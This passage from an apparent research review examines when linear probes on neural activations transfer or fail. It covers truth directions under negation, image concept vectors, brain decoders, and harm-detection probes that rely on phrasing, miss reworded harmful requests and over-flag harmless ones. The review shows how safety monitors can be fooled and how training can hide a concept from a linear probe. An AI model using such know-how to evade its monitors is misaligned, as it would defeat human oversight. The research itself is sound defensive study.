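| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we multiply the second and third rows by 6.67 and the fourth by −13.33, they add up to 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is XOR. Other weights give "A and B", or A alone. The network wasn't trained to compute XOR, but its neurons respond in enough different ways for a linear readout to construct it.

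In Newgas's solutions, reading XOR takes larger weights than reading A, with a weight vector about 2.4 times as long. The usual training penalty on large weights would therefore favour A over XOR, although he notes that some penalties can reverse this.

We can also use his neurons to test whether a probe trained without B still works when B is present. With one neuron of each kind, a difference-of-means probe trained on texts without B separates those with A from those without it by 0.025. When B is present, the separation falls to 0.0175, or 70 per cent of that, but the original threshold still classifies all four cases correctly. The probe therefore transfers even though the XOR of A and B is perfectly readable in this toy network.

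Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, describe a related effect in untrained networks. They passed two varying numbers through a random network and tried to recover them with a linear readout. With about 100 outputs, recovery was nearly perfect. But in wide networks, a linear function of the two numbers explained only about a fifth of the variance in the outputs. The rest was nonlinear structure that the readout ignored. They note that a linear readout can recover almost any sufficiently smooth quantity from a rich enough set of random features.

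This seems to conflict with Marks's shuffled-weights control, where XOR was not readable. The two results are compatible if the shuffled model didn't produce enough different responses to the speaker and the negation. In a small follow-up experiment with random networks, XOR was readable only when the input contained many copies of each concept, which supports this explanation. Trained language models may well have similar redundancy, but nobody has shown that it explains the Alice and Bob result.

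Another proposal is that models represent basic concepts more strongly because these are more useful for predicting text. XORs would then be weak, and combinations of three or more concepts weaker still, which would also answer the objection about a million combinations. Marks gave most weight to a different explanation, in which a probe builds XOR from many useful concepts that each correlate slightly with some combination of A and B. Under all of these accounts, a probe can transfer as long as s is small. A researcher can't use them to predict which pairs of concepts will have a large s, so still has to test for it.

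### Truth and negation

The clearest natural case of a large s is the one where Marks's probe did badly. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why probes for truth trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They approximate the activation of a statement as

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones, so it is an XOR component with the sign reversed.

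The product τ·p is the truth value of a statement with any "not" removed, and t_P tracks this value. For example, "Paris is not in Australia" is true and negated, so its product is −1, and "Paris is in Australia" is false. A model presumably has to work out this truth value before it can apply the negation, which makes this XOR much more useful than the one for Alice.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction t_G + t_P. On negated statements, truth moves the activation along t_G − t_P. The probe's margin on negated statements is proportional to ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖², so it is zero when the two vectors are equally long.

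Bürger and colleagues estimated the directions t_G and t_P at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements on several topics. On topics left out of training, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 for both kinds of statement, while t_P had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or", and statements in German, didn't reveal a third direction of comparable importance. The researchers found the same two-direction pattern in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models.

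The repaired detector learns t_G from affirmative and negated statements, along with a second direction that distinguishes the two, because they need slightly different thresholds. It then fits a logistic regression to the scores along both directions. On new topics it was 93.9 per cent accurate, compared with 94.6 per cent for ordinary logistic regression trained on the same statements. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from including negated statements in training.

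The detector did outperform logistic regression on lies that the model told in role-play, such as when it played an estate agent hiding a termite problem. The detector was 94 per cent accurate, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression. But the size of this advantage is uncertain because the test had only 104 unambiguous replies from 26 scenarios, and one of the researchers sorted them by hand.

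### The failure depends on the layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the negation test at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, so it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. The probe transferred well to negated statements in the middle layers.

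The strengths of the two directions explain this pattern. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each one accounted for:

| Layer | General direction t_G | Direction t_P, which reverses with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

The ratio of these shares is s² if the directions are roughly perpendicular. At layer 7 the ratio is 3.8, and the formula gives a margin of −0.58 times the original, which reverses the ranking. At layer 12 the ratio is 1 and the margin is 0. By layer 16 t_G is stronger than t_P, so the margin is positive again. The formula is only approximate for logistic regression, which the probes used, but it correctly predicts both the reversal and the recovery.

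Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing, and that Bürger and colleagues happened to study the layer where it was most balanced. This suggests that moving a probe to a later layer may be an easy way to fix its failures on negated statements. But a researcher would first have to know to test negated statements, because the probe is almost perfect on affirmative ones at all of these layers.

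The choice of layer also complicates comparisons between models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues argue that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the model matters more than the type of probe. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer and used only one layer per model, about 30 to 40 per cent of the way through the network. A model that resolves negation slightly earlier would look more consistent at that depth, even if all the models did equally well in later layers.

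Their control does show that probes can't detect truth in just any large network. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, the AUROC of four kinds of probe on statements about animals fell from 1 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

Context other than negation can also change a truth probe. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the probe direction became almost perpendicular to the one for bare statements, and probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy in some layers. When the team kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions stayed closely aligned, so the question was not the main cause. With "Answer:" in place, even the meaningless opening "Green table running bright" produced low cosines between the directions in most layers. A developer could easily introduce a change this large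 without noticing by training a probe on plain statements and then running it on prompts in a chat template.

### Two concepts on one axis

The target in the truth example has its own direction as well as one that reverses, but a small text classifier that circulated as an interpretability puzzle in 2026 contains a concept with no direction of its own. The classifier detects eight simple properties of a text, such as whether it mentions food, a colour or a country, with over 95 per cent accuracy on each. Linear probes on a 64-dimensional hidden layer had an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties, but 0.487 for "mentions a country", which is no better than chance. A small nonlinear network detected country mentions from the same activations with an AUROC of 0.987.

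The classifier stores the country on the same axis as food. The side of the axis shows whether the text mentions food, and the distance from the centre shows whether it mentions a country. Invented positions make the arrangement easier to follow:

| Text mentions | Position on the axis |
|---|---|
| Food only | 2 |
| Food and a country | 0.5 |
| A country only | −0.5 |
| Neither | −2 |

Texts with and without a country both have an average position of 0, so the difference of means is 0. No threshold on the axis separates them either, because the texts with a country lie between the two groups without one. Squaring the position does separate them. In the real classifier, the squared position on the food axis detected countries with an AUROC of 0.976.

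Correlation can't explain the shared axis, because all four combinations of food and country were about equally common in the 1,500 test texts. The country label also wasn't just a combination of two other properties. The best of 63 candidates, which included the XOR of every pair, matched it only 51 per cent of the time.

The arrangement is the extreme case of the margin formula. In the invented example, adding a country moves a food text by −1.5 and a text without food by +1.5. These changes average to 0, leaving only the part that reverses. A linear probe for countries trained only on texts about food would do very well when tested on such texts but would rank all other texts in reverse.

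The food probe is also affected, but less severely. Food moves the position by 4 when no country is present and by 1 when one is, so a food probe trained on texts without countries keeps only a quarter of its margin on texts that mention them. The direction stays the same, so the cosine between the two food directions would be 1 and would not reveal the smaller effect.

A puzzle isn't evidence that language models store important concepts in this way. But a follow-up experiment deliberately produced similar concealment by penalising the classifier during training whenever a linear probe could read the country. The linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.519, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.974 and the classifier was still about 95 per cent accurate. The texts with a country had split into two clusters with the other texts between them, although the training didn't specify that arrangement.

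## Evidence from vision, brain recordings and hyperdimensional computing

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model. When a probe fails on one of these models, overlapping directions, correlated training texts and context-dependent encoding are often equally plausible explanations. Researchers in other fields have more control. Vision researchers can draw images in which two concepts always appear together, neuroscientists can choose every situation that an animal faces, and researchers in hyperdimensional computing can add a known number of inputs into one vector.

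### Concept vectors in image models

Researchers who study image models call a linear probe's weights a *concept activation vector* and mostly use these vectors to explain a model's decisions. The usual measure, the TCAV score, is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the concept vector raises the model's output for that class. If the score for stripes and zebras is 0.9, a small step towards "stripes" raises the model's "zebra" output for 90 per cent of zebra images. Random vectors typically score close to 0.5.

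In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) used an artificial dataset called Elements to test what such vectors contain. Each image shows four shapes with various colours and textures, and the researchers decide which combinations can occur. They trained a separate network on each of three versions of the dataset.

| Rule for the images | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
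|---|---|
| Colour and shape are independent | No positive similarity |
| Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have any colour | Slightly positive |
| Red and triangle always occur together | Almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept |

The second version produced a misleading explanation. The network had to recognise striped triangles of any colour, so redness was irrelevant, and it made no errors on the 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. Yet "red" got a high TCAV score for that class. The vector for "red" pointed partly towards "triangle", so a step along it also moved the network's representation of the image towards "triangle".

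This is a clear case of correlation, but the correlation may have come from the images used to train the probes rather than from the network. Nicolson and colleagues took those images from the same restricted versions they used to train the networks. In the third version, every image of red shapes was also an image of triangles, so the two probes had the same kind of positive examples, and their vectors would have been similar in any network. Training the third network's probes on images from the first version would show whether the network itself had merged the two concepts.

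The vectors for red, green and blue often had negative cosines with each other. Nicolson and colleagues infer that the network encodes the fact that a shape has only one colour. The choice of negative examples could also explain the negative cosines. Suppose the three colours have perpendicular directions of equal length. The positive images for red contain only red shapes, and the negative images contain all three colours equally. The difference-of-means probe for red is then proportional to (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and the one for green to (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). The cosine between these probes is −0.5, although the colours' own directions are perpendicular.

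The choice of negative examples also affected results on real medical images. Nicolson and colleagues trained probes for features that dermatologists look for in skin lesions. With random images as negatives, accuracy was 50 to 65 per cent. With images that lacked the feature, it rose to 60 to 75 per cent, but vectors with opposite meanings were then often the most similar pairs. "Regular vascular structures" had a cosine of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and a zero or negative cosine with every other feature. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative images caused this, and concluded that neither set of vectors could explain the model's diagnoses. The same problem affected the language-model probes that Reblitz-Richardson trained with one shared set of neutral statements.

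### The same stripes in a different place

The way an image model encodes a concept can also depend on context, such as the concept's position in the image. The networks in these experiments are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. Their activations have separate entries for each region, so stripes on the left change different entries from stripes on the right.

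Nicolson and colleagues trained probes on images with stripes on only one side. The probes' weights were large on that side and close to 0 elsewhere. They also examined a network that had learned the class "striped triangles on the left". The vector for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score for this class, while the score for stripes on the right was often no different from the scores of random vectors. A stripe detector trained only on left-hand examples would probably miss stripes on the right, even though the network represents both.

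In this case the remedy is to give the probe the same weights at every position. Averaging a language model's activations over tokens before probing has much the same effect for position in a text. But the image researchers knew in advance that position mattered and which entries belonged to which region, whereas a language model's activation doesn't have separate blocks of entries for English and Japanese, or for questions and commands.

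### Accurate probes trained without the target

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, asked how accurate a probe could be if its training images never contained the target. They used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 148 kinds of object such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each object they:

1. trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it;
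2. ran this probe on further images without the object until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them;
3. trained a second probe to distinguish those 50 false positives from the original 50 images without the object.

The second probe's direction is a *false-positive vector*. On a balanced test for the real object, the false-positive probes were 74 per cent accurate on average, against 81 per cent for the ordinary ones. The average cosine between the false-positive and ordinary directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in similar rooms.

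Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes get much of their accuracy from spurious correlations, such as the one between cars and roads. Their result shows that a probe can be fairly accurate even when its training images don't contain its target. It is weaker evidence about what the ordinary probe detects, because they used the ordinary probe to select those images.

To see why, suppose there is no correlated concept and an ordinary probe reads only the target direction d₁, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction and a threshold of 0.5. Its false positives are images without the target whose noise along d₁ exceeds the threshold. They average 0.76 in that direction and 0 in all others. With enough images, a difference-of-means probe trained on them points exactly along d₁ and is 83 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for the original.

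Changing the images gives better evidence. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of test images with random images that didn't contain the object, and called the resulting accuracy *hard accuracy*. They also calculated a *segmentation score*, the share of the positive contributions to a probe's score that comes from inside the object's outline. They applied these measures to several ways of training probes, but not to the false-positive vectors.

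| Training method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Logistic regression, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Object outlines, same weights everywhere | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

Chance is 50 per cent, so the ordinary probe loses most of its advantage over guessing when the background changes. Synthetic images that maximised the scores also suggested that the probe relies on backgrounds. The boat images contained water, and the horse images contained grass or hay. For buildings, the probe often relied on an upper corner of the image, possibly to detect sky.

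The outline method labels each region of the image instead of the whole image. A stretch of road beside a car then counts as a negative example, which supplies the combination "road but no car" that whole-image labels leave out. The method therefore depends less on the background, but even the best of these probes reached only 60.7 per cent on the edited images. Some of the drop may come from the editing itself, since an object pasted onto an unrelated scene looks unlike anything in the training set.

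More data helped logistic regression but not the difference of means. If a road appears in 99 of 100 car images, the one image without a road hardly changes the average, but logistic regression can shift its boundary to fit that image.

A third measure was less informative. It tests whether edits such as flipping an image or adding noise move the activation along the probe's direction, with 1 meaning no movement. Every method scored above 0.9, but in an activation with roughly 100,000 entries, a random direction would score above 0.99 because it is nearly perpendicular to any given change.

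Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried to repair the ordinary probes by removing their component along the false-positive vector. In an example for cars, this made vegetation and road much less prominent in the synthetic image. But when the cosine between the probe and the false-positive vector is 0.62, this removes 38 per cent of the probe's squared length, some of which could represent the target concept.

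### A peafowl among firemen

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, looked for correlated concepts directly in a classifier's weights. They trained a linear layer on top of CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases in the same space, to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The weights for each class started as CLIP's vector for the class name. Because weights and phrases share a space, the researchers could check which unrelated phrases the trained weights resembled.

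For "fire truck", one such phrase was "firemen". An image generator made 1,000 pictures for each of two prompts. When the prompt was a photo of a peafowl, the classifier recognised the peafowl in every picture. When the prompt was "firemen and a peafowl", it recognised the peafowl in 5.3 per cent of the pictures and labelled 93.4 per cent as fire trucks.

An ordinary test set would almost never reveal this, because it contains hardly any peafowl with firemen. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of correlation from that of overlap. Păduraru and colleagues ranked phrases by their similarity to the final weights, and CLIP's vectors for "fire truck" and "firemen" may have overlapped before the classifier's training started. The classifier also has to choose one of 1,000 classes, so its score for "peafowl" could remain high while the score for "fire truck" overtakes it. In that case,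 a separate yes-or-no probe for peafowl might still have worked.

Backgrounds and extra objects in images are also easier to replace than the corresponding features of text. We can paste a car onto a photo of a beach, but removing the harm from a request changes its subject or tone.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

Neuroscientists train linear decoders on the firing rates of many neurons, much as language-model researchers train probes on activations. They can also design a task where every combination of the relevant variables occurs equally often, so that those variables are uncorrelated.

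Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and decisions, have *mixed selectivity*, meaning they respond to more than one variable. The mixing is linear if the variables' effects on the neuron's firing add up, and nonlinear otherwise, such as when a neuron fires strongly for a particular picture only during a particular task.

*The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey saw two of four pictures in sequence and then had to either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions.

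If every neuron had only added up the effects of the first picture, the second picture and the task, the average responses to the 24 conditions would have spanned at most 8 dimensions. The recorded responses spanned close to the maximum of 24. A linear decoder could therefore separate the conditions in a huge number of ways, including XOR-like ones that additive responses wouldn't allow. Rigotti and colleagues also removed each neuron's preference for a variable and could still decode the variable from the population.

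The number of dimensions dropped when the monkey made a mistake, although a decoder could still identify the pictures. This suggests that the combinations are useful to the animal. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" in Marks's experiment, by contrast, has no obvious use.

### Training in one condition and testing in another

Nonlinear mixing lets a decoder read more combinations, but it should also make it harder for the decoder to generalise. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) measured both effects in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*. They recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas of two monkeys.

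The monkeys learned whether to hold or release a button for each of four pictures, and which pictures led to a reward. All of these rules switched from time to time without warning. The current set of rules was a hidden variable called context. Four pictures in two contexts gave eight conditions.

An ordinary decoder for context is trained and tested on trials from all eight conditions. *Cross-condition generalization performance* is the accuracy of a decoder trained on some of the conditions in each context and tested on the others. It is a version of the two-by-two test in which the decoder is trained on only part of the grid. A strong XOR component lowers this accuracy to chance or below, as it does for a probe for A trained without B and tested with B.

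Just before a picture appeared, when the monkey had to remember which rules applied, decoders for context and for the outcome of the previous trial generalised to new conditions above chance in all three brain areas. A decoder for the previous action generalised in both prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although it could read the action there when trained on all the conditions.

The eight conditions can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Most of these divisions don't correspond to anything in the task, but the average decoding accuracy over all 35 was well above chance. The brain areas therefore supported both arbitrary combinations and decoders that generalise. We would expect this if the XOR components are present but weak, and it is probably the best answer to the argument that readable XORs must stop probes from transferring. In the hippocampus, however, the decoder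 failed in new conditions despite high accuracy across the training conditions.

These experiments isolate context-dependent encoding better than anything available for language models, because the design removes correlations between the main variables. However, the data combine neurons recorded in many separate sessions, and the firing rates are noisy. A language model gives the same activation each time it processes a text, so decoding an XOR component from it is weaker evidence that the component is strong than decoding one from a brain would be.

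### Why a decoder's weights are not the signal

Brain imaging researchers often want to know where in the brain a signal comes from. *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) explains why looking for the largest weights in a decoder can give the wrong answer.

Suppose sensor 1 records the signal s plus interference a, for example from blinking, and sensor 2 records only the interference:

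x₁ = s + a

x₂ = a

The weights (1, −1) recover s perfectly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. Sensor 2 contains none of the signal, and the decoder uses it only to cancel the interference, but a map of the weights makes both sensors look equally important. In the notation for overlapping concepts, the signal's direction is (1, 0), the interference lies along (1, 1), their overlap is 0.71, and (1, −1) are the fully corrected weights.

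Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights w into a *pattern*, which shows how the signal appears in the data:

pattern = Σw / variance of the score

Σ is the covariance matrix of the recordings. The formula divides each sensor's covariance with the decoder's score by the variance of the score. If the blinks are unrelated to the signal, sensor 2's covariance with the score is 0 and the pattern is (1, 0), which is correct.

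For a yes-or-no target, the pattern is closely related to the difference-of-means probe. If the weights come from linear discriminant analysis, multiplying them by Σ gives a multiple of the difference of means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore list the difference of means as "Pattern-CAV".

The conversion corrects only for overlap. If people blink more in one experimental condition than in the other, sensor 2 does correlate with the score, and the blinks become part of the pattern. This fits the results with image backgrounds, where the difference of means had the lowest hard accuracy and lowest segmentation score.

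The same algebra applies to language models, but its interpretation is less certain there. Electrical signals from different parts of the brain physically add up at a sensor on the scalp, while researchers still only hypothesize that a language model's activation is a sum of concept directions.

### Correcting for brain size

Men have larger brains than women on average, so a decoder that predicts sex from a brain scan may only be measuring brain size. In *How to Control for Confounds in Decoding Analyses of Neuroimaging Data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2019) used structural scans from 217 people to investigate whether anything other than size distinguished the sexes.

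They first tried balancing the data by selecting people until brain size no longer correlated with sex. This made the decoder look better than it should have, because simulations showed that the selection tended to discard people who were hard to classify or whom the decoder would have misclassified. The same problem could arise when a set of texts is balanced by deleting examples, but the finding doesn't apply to a set that was balanced from the start.

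Snoek and colleagues next tried confound regression, which predicts each feature of the scan from brain size and subtracts the prediction. When they did this for the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, accuracy was too low, and in some realistic cases it was significantly below chance.

A toy example with two men and two women shows how that can happen. Suppose brain size identifies sex perfectly. Regressing out brain size then makes the average of every feature equal for men and women. Say one feature is 1 and −1 for the two men after this correction, and 1 and −1 for the two women. We leave out one person at a time, train on the other three, and assign the missing person to the sex with the nearer average.

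If we leave out the man at 1, the remaining man is at −1 and the women average 0. The missing man is nearer to the women's average, so the decoder gets him wrong. It gets the other three people wrong for the same reason, so accuracy is 0 per cent. The correction made the two groups' full averages equal, so if a group's training data average below that shared value, its test data must average above it, and vice versa.

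The solution is to fit the regression on the training set alone, apply it to the test set, and repeat this for each split of the data. Accuracy was then above chance in the brain scans, and the bias also disappeared in the simulations.

This isolates a mistake in correcting for a correlated concept, and the same mistake is easy to make with language models. If a researcher estimates a direction for text length from all the texts and erases it before splitting them into training and test sets, the test set influences the correction. An AUROC below 0.5 after such a step may therefore be unrelated to how the model encodes the target.

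Brain size is an unusually convenient confound, though, because researchers can measure it as a single number, unlike the formatting cue in tests of evaluation awareness.

### Several inputs in one vector

Hyperdimensional computing is a machine-learning method that turns each input into a vector of perhaps 10,000 entries, called a hypervector. Each entry depends on a random mixture of the whole input, so the information is spread across all the entries. To classify an input, the system compares its hypervector with a prototype for each class and chooses the class with the most similar prototype.

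Computing the hypervector is the step that takes the most computation. Zhao, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Superposed Inference for Hyperdimensional Computing*, reduced this computation by processing several inputs together. They scrambled each input with its own fixed key, which reorders the entries and flips the signs of some of them. Then they added the scrambled inputs and computed one hypervector for the sum. They used a separate set of prototypes for each key to recover a class for each input.

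The other inputs are pure interference, and the researchers know exactly how many there are. They also group the inputs at random, so correlation does not affect the results. The table gives average accuracy on ten datasets of images, text, speech and sensor readings.

| Inputs sharing one hypervector | Adapted prototypes | Adapted, with doubtful cases rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary method, no adaptation) | 84.4% | |
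| 2 | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 77.3% | 81.7% |

Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points with two inputs (standard error 0.8), which could be chance, and by 7.1 points with four (standard error 1.0). Zhao and colleagues tested up to ten inputs, and accuracy fell faster as the number of inputs grew.

"Adapted" means that the researchers adjusted the prototypes on mixed inputs and left the keys and encoding unchanged. Prototypes made only from single inputs did worse at every load. Twenty rounds of adaptation gave 86 to 92 per cent of the improvement from 100 rounds. As with logistic regression and overlapping concepts, the training data have to include the interference.

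The last column comes from recomputing the 20 per cent of cases in which the two best classes had the closest scores. These cases contained about 67 per cent of the errors with two inputs and 54 per cent with four. It may likewise be sensible to use extra computation on a probe's low-confidence answers, although many errors remain among the confident ones.

Zhao and colleagues derive how strongly the inputs interfere. With K inputs of equal length and n entries in each, the typical alignment between one input and the rest is proportional to

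√((K − 1)/n)

This is the estimate √(k/d) for random concept directions, with K − 1 interfering inputs in place of k active concepts. The measured alignments matched the prediction almost exactly, with an average ratio of 1.001, so the estimate works for random directions.

However, accuracy fell faster than expected from the square root, probably because the encoding is nonlinear. Adding inputs multiplies the similarity to every prototype by roughly the same factor. With the study's settings, I calculate that this factor is about 0.61 for two inputs, 0.37 for three and 0.22 for four.

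That factor doesn't change which class ranks first, but the random error from using a limited number of hypervector entries stays the same size. Relative to the signal, this error is 2.7 times as large with four inputs as with two. Longer hypervectors reduce it. With four inputs, adaptation and rechecking, the accuracy loss was 8.3 points with 1,000 entries and 2.7 points with 10,000.

The common factor would affect a probe with a fixed threshold much more. A threshold set at half the normal score would miss typical positive cases once three inputs shared a hypervector, even if the classes were still ranked correctly.

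The decline in accuracy itself doesn't transfer to language models. Random keys keep the inputs nearly perpendicular, and the inputs all have the same length. A language model learns its concept directions and represents some concepts far more strongly than others, and many concepts often occur together. The number of active concepts therefore predicts the loss of accuracy less well in language models.

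## Harmful and harmless requests on the same subject

Harmful requests tend to share vocabulary and phrasing, and a probe trained to detect harm may learn to detect those features instead of harm. The word "malware" is probably more common in harmful requests than in ordinary ones, but security staff also ask about malware every day. A probe that mainly detects vocabulary would flag these requests and miss harmful ones that use unfamiliar words.

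A probe can't detect a user's real purpose or authorisation unless the text mentions them, although researchers often say they want a probe to detect intent. A toxicology student and a poisoner can send the same question, and the model then computes the same activation for both. *The Entanglement Wall* therefore labels each request by the action it asks for.

### Accurate on familiar datasets, wrong on new ones

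Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained maximum-margin classifiers on the final-layer activations of seven language models. Accuracy was above 98 per cent when the training and test requests came from the same datasets. They then trained classifiers on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful requests from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on datasets not used in training.

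The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models. The last column gives a rough AUROC, calculated from the Dolly and AdvBench figures by assuming that scores in both datasets follow bell curves of the same width.

| Model and harmful training set | Familiar datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) | Rough AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 0.73 |
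| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.24 |

Each of the new datasets contains only one class, so accuracy on a dataset can't show whether the probe's threshold is displaced or the probe no longer ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. For example, a probe that flags none of 100 harmful requests could still score all of them above every harmless request, or all of them below.

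Testing a classifier on a harmless dataset and a harmful one at the same threshold gives a false-positive rate and a true-positive rate, which are enough to estimate roughly how well it ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. The Llama classifiers probably still ranked AdvBench requests above Dolly ones more often than not, so a better threshold would have recovered some of the loss. The second Gemma classifier flagged 10.2 per cent of the harmless requests and only 1.2 per cent of the harmful ones, which suggests that it tended to rank harmless requests higher.

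The form of the requests could explain the reversal. The two harmful training sets consist mainly of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions. Because form correlates with the harmfulness label in training, a classifier that learned to separate questions from instructions would do very well on its training datasets and then treat AdvBench's instructions as harmless.

### Same phrasing, different content

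High accuracy on familiar datasets is weak evidence that a classifier detects harmfulness. Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier on only the counts of words or short word sequences (n-grams), and it was 84 to 100 per cent accurate on familiar datasets, usually above 95. Classifiers on the first layer of three models, where the model has combined little information across words, also reached 94 to 98 per cent. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough for high accuracy on these datasets, although this doesn't prove that the final-layer classifiers relied on it.

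To separate content from phrasing, the team asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful parts of requests with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers got only 8 to 37 per cent of these cleaned requests right, which means that they still flagged most of them. (The paper is inconsistent about which answer counts as right here, but its next experiment makes sense only if the right answer is "harmless".)

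GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench requests without changing their meaning. Accuracy on them rose from 21–37 per cent to 83–100 per cent.

This is good evidence that phrasing matters a great deal, but the comparison has two limitations. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sounded like the original words, which produced some odd sentences, and rephrasing would have removed the oddness along with the original pattern. The experiment also didn't test harmful content in the new phrasing, so we can't tell how much the classifiers respond to content once the familiar phrasing is gone. The tests on unseen datasets come closest to this case, and there the classifiers missed most harmful requests.

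The language models themselves did much better than the probes. When asked directly whether requests were safe, three models classified between 96.5 and 100 per cent correctly on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They had an explicit question and further computation, so this doesn't show that a linear probe could have recovered the answer from the original activation. But it does make it unlikely that the probes failed because the models couldn't distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones.

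### Alarming words in safe prompts

XSTest is designed to expose reliance on alarming words. It contains 250 safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe ones that reuse the same words, such as "How can I kill a person?" Wang and colleagues' classifiers flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the safe prompts.

The five main probes in *The Entanglement Wall* flagged at most 1.2 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, but most of the harmless requests in the study's own matched pairs. The probes' harmful training examples came from AdvBench, whose long instructions look unlike XSTest's short questions, and this difference in form may have kept the XSTest scores low. A low false-positive rate on XSTest is therefore poor evidence that a probe can separate harmful from harmless requests on the same subject.

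### Seventy matched pairs

The two members of a matched pair share a subject and differ in the action requested. For example, one might ask for help analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation, and the other for help adapting it for an attack. *The Entanglement Wall* tested probes on such pairs in four steps:

1. It built a difference-of-means probe for each model from 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 harmless Alpaca ones.
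2. It used another 200 requests from these datasets to choose the layer and to set a threshold that about 95 per cent of the harmful ones exceeded.
3. It checked the probe on 320 further AdvBench requests and the 250 safe XSTest prompts.
4. It applied the same probe and threshold to the matched pairs.

Language models drafted the pairs, and a researcher reviewed each one by hand. The main set has 70 pairs, and three other sets add 380 more.

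| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
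| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The probes caught nearly all the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69 to 99 per cent of the harmless ones. A company that used one of them to filter requests would block most legitimate work on these subjects.

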